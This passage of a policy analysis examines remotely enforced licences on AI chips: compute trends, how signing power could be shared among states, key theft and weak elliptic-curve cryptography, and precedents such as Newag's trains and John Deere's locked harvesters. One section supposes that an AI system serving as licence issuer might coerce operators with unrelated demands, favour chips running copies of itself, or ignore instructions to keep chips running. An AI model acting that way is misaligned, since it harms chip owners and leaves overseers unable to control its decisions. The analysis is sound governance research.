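In three years, a project that would need 10,000 chips for most of a year today could need only 1,000 chips for less than four months. Compute requirements may also fall faster than in the past, given the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. Locks can't prevent this, because people can think of better algorithms without unlocking a chip. MIRI's treaty would therefore also ban research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train, a far more intrusive rule than a limit on chips.

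Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar argument about trade. It predicts that smuggling and better algorithms will defeat any single point of control, and recommends combining limits on training with checks on who uses powerful models and who rents chips through the cloud. Its main example is DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released a very capable model despite American export controls. DeepSeek's success shows that developers can adapt to having fewer chips, but not that chips have stopped mattering, since Chinese developers still seem to be training on banned Nvidia hardware.

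Aarne and Petrie answer that better algorithms usually help large developers too. A developer with 100 times as much computing power should stay ahead, and could use its more capable models to build defences against weaker models. Enforcement would then have to cover only the most advanced models of the day, and regulators could let older capabilities spread.

That is a good answer for dangers that people can defend against in time, such as many cyberattacks. It is weaker for biological weapons, where one attack could kill a great many people before anyone had built a defence. It also assumes that somebody is allowed to stay ahead of secret projects. Under a long halt like the one MIRI wants, the permitted models would stop improving while secret projects caught up.

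### Slow, costly and visible

Locks may be enough if they make a large secret project so slow, expensive and conspicuous that governments can find it before it finishes, even if the locks don't stop everyone from ever training a forbidden model. They would leave such a project with two poor options. It could set up a laboratory to break the locks on thousands of chips, ruining many of the chips in the process, or collect thousands of older chips that governments were trying to track.

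Either option would leave signs that investigators could look for. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to study satellite images for unexplained buildings, investigate possible front companies and watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour.

A slow project gives investigators more chances to discover it. Suppose they have a 5% chance of discovering a secret data centre each week it operates. If 10,000 chips have to run for 289 days, the chance of discovery before the end is about 88%. After three years of better algorithms, the same chips would finish in 11 days, and the chance would fall to about 8%. The 5% is invented, and investigators might also notice the months of buying and building beforehand. But the calculation suggests this defence will work best in the next few years, before many locked chips exist.

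It also works better against secret projects than open ones. If a government announced that it was leaving an agreement and unlocking its chips, other countries would already know, but they would still have to decide how to respond. They would face the same decision after finding a hidden site. Aarne and Petrie cite Operation Outside the Box, in which Israel identified a secret nuclear reactor in Syria, as an example of how intelligence agencies can support international rules. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007.

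## Who controls the licences

A chip with an expiring licence makes almost no decisions, and it can't choose a target or try another method if the first one fails. People who fear autonomous enforcement mostly fear the judgement behind it, and under a licensing scheme the licence issuer exercises that judgement. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the signing key as the real governing authority, and the custody of that key as a basic trust assumption.

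Moving the danger to the issuer limits it, because an issuer that goes wrong can stop chips or let them run but can't use them to attack anyone. Still, these limited powers over each chip add up. If every chip in a country ran on one-day licences with no reserve, the issuer could stop the country's AI computing within a day by not renewing the licences.

Ansari lists several ways central control could go wrong. Established AI companies might influence the issuer and use it against smaller competitors. Officials might hold back academic or open-source research, and an authoritarian government might punish its opponents. The ability to disable chips remotely would also give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over infrastructure that other countries depend on.

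### An AI system as the issuer

Software would have to sign most licences because there would be so many of them. An issuer might also let an AI system judge the applications, since the system could read reports from thousands of data centres much faster than officials could.

That system would hold all the issuer's power. It could refuse to renew an operator's licences until the operator gave in to an unrelated demand, or favour chips that ran copies of itself. It could also do great harm by mistake. If it wrongly concluded that a common training method was dangerous, it might refuse licences all at once to every developer who used it. Each chip's action would still be narrow and reversible, but the scheme would now include an autonomous system capable of broad coercion, which reversible enforcement is supposed to avoid.

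*Resourced Authority* proposes that the chip report only facts, such as how much computation it has done, while a slower process elsewhere decides whether there was any harm. The chip would also enforce a maximum that no licence could exceed. This would restrain an AI issuer that allowed too much computation, but it would not help if the issuer refused everyone a licence.

### Three states and four arrangements

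The main alternative to trusting one issuer is to share the power among several states. For example, states A, B and C could each hold a private key, and every chip could contain the three matching public keys. The designers would then choose how many states must sign a licence or a new rule.

| Signatures required | Who can disable C's chips by refusing licences | Who can block a new rule | Who can hold the whole system hostage |
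|---|---|---|---|
| A's alone | A | A | A |
| Any one of the three | Only all three together, so C can protect itself | Only all three together | Only all three together |
| Any two | A and B together, or C with either of them | Any two | Any two |
| All three | Any one | Any one | Any one |

More generally, if *n* states have one signature each and *k* of them must sign, it takes *k* states to approve something and *n* − *k* + 1 to block it. The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so each additional signature required for approval reduces by one the number of states needed to block it.

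A state that fears a shutdown wants licences to need few signatures, because they keep chips running, and rule changes to need many, because new rules usually restrict chips. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough, while every approving state would have to sign a change to the rules.

If a chip needs only one state's signature, any of the states can shelter a violator. When a company in state C breaks an agreed limit, A and B can refuse to license its chips, but C can keep signing licences for them. The arrangement works against smugglers and terrorists whom no state wants to protect, but it can't hold C itself to a compute limit. That would require a rule on the chip that C can't change alone.

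If a single government controls the licences, enforcement is simple and decisions are quick. Courts and elections might keep that government in check at home. Foreign owners would have neither protection, which is one reason buyers abroad distrust chips that can be switched off remotely.

A majority can disguise an attack on one member as a neutral rule. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a ruleset that slows a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. The other states might do this to settle a political dispute or to force a leading developer to share its technology. Some people would welcome this as a check on a state that was becoming too powerful, and states might agree to it if they didn't know which of them would be outvoted.

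Each major state would probably insist on enough votes to block a rule by itself. Aarne and Petrie put this at *n* − *k* votes, where *n* is the total and *k* is the number needed to pass a rule, but the correct number is *n* − *k* + 1. If a rule needs seven votes out of ten, a state needs four votes to block it, since three would leave the seven needed to pass it.

Unanimity protects each state from rules it hasn't accepted, but it lets the approver least worried about AI decide how strict the rules are. Unanimity is also harder to reach in a larger group. If each state independently had an 80% chance of accepting a proposal, three states would all accept it 51% of the time, and ten states 11%. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one collective signature, which would give them a say without adding many vetoes.

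Even a fair division of signatures could fail if one side built a hidden weakness into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie consider putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs don't match. Neither bloc could then secretly let its own chips break the rules. But either could presumably lock the other's chips by making its processor give a different output, so this design has the same problem as unanimity.

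### When the rules expire

Requiring unanimity is more dangerous when rulesets expire. In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, the earliest rulesets might last one month, so that owners install corrections quickly, and later ones three months or more. If the states haven't all agreed on a new ruleset before the current one expires, every chip locks or falls back to its baseline ruleset.

Suppose the current rules expire on 31 March, and C refuses to sign new ones unless A shares its best AI model. If A doesn't give in, all three states lose their computing on 1 April. C can make this threat more easily if it has few chips. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a state that has secretly learned to unlock its chips, because its refusal would shut down its rivals while it kept computing.

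They therefore propose requiring fewer signatures to extend the existing rules. If any one state can sign an extension, A and B can keep their chips running under the old rules while they continue negotiating with C.

This remedy creates an opportunity to cheat. If researchers discovered a new danger and all three states agreed to stricter rules, state A could publicly sign the new ruleset but secretly sign a three-month extension of the old one and install it on 50,000 chips. Those chips couldn't detect that a newer ruleset existed, so they would keep enforcing the old one. At 40% of full speed, they could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, enough for a large training run that the new rules would forbid.

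Aarne and Petrie offer three defences:

- **Require more signatures for an extension.** If two states must sign, A can't cheat alone. But B and C can then refuse to sign anything and make demands of A.
- **Make chips prove which ruleset they are running.** The chips would also refuse to return to an older version after an update. A could still claim to have lost the chips that it hadn't updated.
- **Keep each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor.** The processor would number everything it signed and refuse to approve two conflicting rulesets. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The processor would also have to withstand the state that had it in its own building.

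If three states have one signature each, no threshold solves both problems. If one signature is enough, one state can cheat, and if two are needed, two states can coerce the third by refusing to sign. The other two defences could make the one-signature version safer, but both depend on hardware that doesn't exist yet.

Some might see the veto as a benefit, since frontier AI could then advance only with the consent of every major state. The veto is easier to accept if a baseline ruleset keeps ordinary services running when negotiations fail.

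### Stolen and destroyed keys

All of these arrangements depend on the right people holding the keys. If a sole issuer lost its key, every chip would stop for good. Backups protect against that, but they can't stop a thief from using a stolen key to sign unlimited licences. To guard against theft, Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence, and keeping keys in secure devices that sign messages without revealing the key.

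Backing up a key makes it less likely to be lost but more likely to be stolen, and splitting it does the opposite. Suppose each place holding a key, or part of one, has a 2% chance of theft and a 2% chance of destruction over some period, independently of the others.

| How the issuer keeps the key | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that nobody can sign |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 2% | 2% |
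| Five complete copies | 9.6% | About 1 in 300 million |
| Five parts, all required | About 1 in 300 million | 9.6% |
| Five parts, any three sufficient | About 1 in 13,000 | About 1 in 13,000 |

Requiring three parts out of five makes both disasters unlikely. Petrie's backups would be encrypted, so five copies would be safer against theft than the table suggests. But a war or a bribed official could affect several sites at once, which would make every split arrangement less safe than it looks.

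Petrie also suggests using a different key for each batch of chips, so that one stolen key wouldn't unlock them all. Thefts would probably become more frequent, because there would be more keys to guard, but each would do less damage. The batches would have to be fairly small. With 10,000 chips in each, the issuer would need 100 keys for every million chips.

### A weakness in the mathematics

Guarding a private key is useless if someone can calculate it from the public key. Petrie's main design uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), which is secure only if that calculation is too difficult to carry out. Petrie doesn't say which elliptic curve the chips would use, although the choice largely determines how difficult the calculation is.

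Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers as well.

Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum methods faster. Its advisory included a list of algorithms to look for. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from this list that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident, because the agency's earlier guidance already preferred larger keys.

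Google's plans fit Valsorda's reading better. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, whose keys use P-256, a common 256-bit curve. Garrett points out in *What do we do with keys?* (2026) that Chrome will still trust authorities that use 2048-bit RSA, an older method. This suggests that P-256 is now the weaker of the two, but it doesn't show how much an attack would cost.

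If Valsorda is right and a manufacturer used a 256-bit curve in Petrie's main design, an attacker could calculate the issuer's private key without opening a chip. All 10,000 security blocks would accept licences forged with it. Splitting the key among several holders wouldn't help, because the attacker wouldn't need to steal any part of it. Using a separate key for each batch would help only if calculating each key took a lot of computing power.

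The chips would also be very hard to repair. Garrett describes a similar problem with the security chips in ordinary computers, many of which support only P-256 and 2048-bit RSA. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) reports that the NSA advisory gives the ability to replace cryptography the same importance as its strength. Petrie's design deliberately gives up that ability by fixing the public key in the circuit, because accepting new keys would give attackers another way to take control of the chip.

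Petrie's mixture of block types, some of them resistant to quantum computers, is meant to limit this kind of failure. If 40% of the blocks used ECDSA, an attacker who broke it could satisfy those blocks, but the rest, which use other methods, would still keep the chip from working properly.

The other methods may weaken too, which is another reason to mix them. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Otto reports that Anthropic has since published a theoretical result that makes the company somewhat less confident in the long-term security of two of the new standards. The company found no practical way to break either.

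Quantum-resistant signatures are also larger. An ECDSA signature on a 256-bit curve is 64 bytes, while the smallest signature under ML-DSA, one of the new standards, is 2,420 bytes. If all 10,000 blocks on a chip used ML-DSA, each renewal would need about 24 megabytes of signatures, compared with 0.6 megabytes under ECDSA. A data centre with 100,000 chips would receive 2.4 terabytes a day. That is manageable, but the circuits that check the signatures would probably have to be larger than the ones Petrie counted.

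### Trains and combine harvesters

A dispute over Polish trains shows how a company could use control over a product after selling it. In 2022, a Polish workshop called SPS couldn't get several trains to start after servicing them, although it had followed the manual. It hired security researchers from a group called Dragon Sector to examine the trains' software. They reported finding code that would lock a train after it had spent several days at certain workshops owned by competitors of the manufacturer, Newag. Newag denied putting in any such code and sued the researchers.

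If the researchers are right, the trains had an automatic, reversible location restriction much like those proposed for AI chips. It harmed the operators and their passengers because a company wrote the rule for its own commercial benefit and told nobody.

In the second case, remote locking served a more sympathetic purpose. In the spring of 2022, Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it ended up more than 1,000 km away in Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. The lock greatly reduced what they gained from the theft, although the machines could still be worth something as spare parts.

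Supporters of chip locks can reasonably cite the stolen harvesters, since a smuggled AI chip is a similar case. But whoever could lock a stolen harvester could probably also lock one that a farmer had paid for. Locking a stolen harvester and locking a paid-for one differ mainly in who uses the power and why, and better locks wouldn't prevent its misuse.

### Checks on the issuer

The Polish operators learned of the alleged rule only after someone hired experts to look for it. To make secret decisions harder, Petrie and colleagues want issuers to be able to prove which licences they have and haven't granted. A public log could help if chips accepted a licence or an extension only with proof that the log contained it. State A could then no longer extend its old rules in secret, because B and C would see the entry. Chrome already requires something similar for website certificates.

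The log would need to record applications as well as licences, because a refusal produces no signature and would otherwise leave no trace. It could identify owners by code numbers to hide how many chips each company had. Log operators would also gain some power. If a licence needed an entry in only one log, A could set up a log that nobody else could see. If it needed an entry in every log, any operator could stop the chips by refusing to accept the entry.

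Human review is a check on automatic refusals. Software could renew any licence that met published conditions, but a person would have to confirm each refusal. The chips would run on one-day licences during the review. In a country with 2,000 data centres, software that refused 1% of them each day would give the reviewers 20 cases a day. If it suddenly refused all 2,000, the reviewers would know from the number alone that something was wrong.

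The reviewers would need their own key for signing the one-day licences, because an AI issuer that had gone wrong could ignore an instruction to keep chips running, and no safeguard inside the issuer can force it to sign. The extra key could also be stolen, but it would be less useful to a thief if chips accepted only a few of its licences in a row. The review would also give a real violator an extra day or so of computing.

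Limits on future rules would protect owners from an issuer that changed its aims. Aarne and Petrie describe a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. In the simplest version, owners never have to install an update, so they accept only updates that give them more freedom. The states would have to start with very strict rules, since they couldn't tighten them after discovering a new danger. They also couldn't make owners install a fix for a security flaw.

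If some workloads were permitted irrevocably, such as running a particular AI model with its safeguards on, the issuer could not later block them. Petrie and colleagues warn that individual states might undermine the shared rules if they could grant themselves such permissions. State A, for example, could permanently approve its own forbidden training run. Requiring all three signatures would prevent this. The veto would be less dangerous here than elsewhere, because C could refuse to approve a new medical model but could never withdraw its approval from one that hospitals already used.
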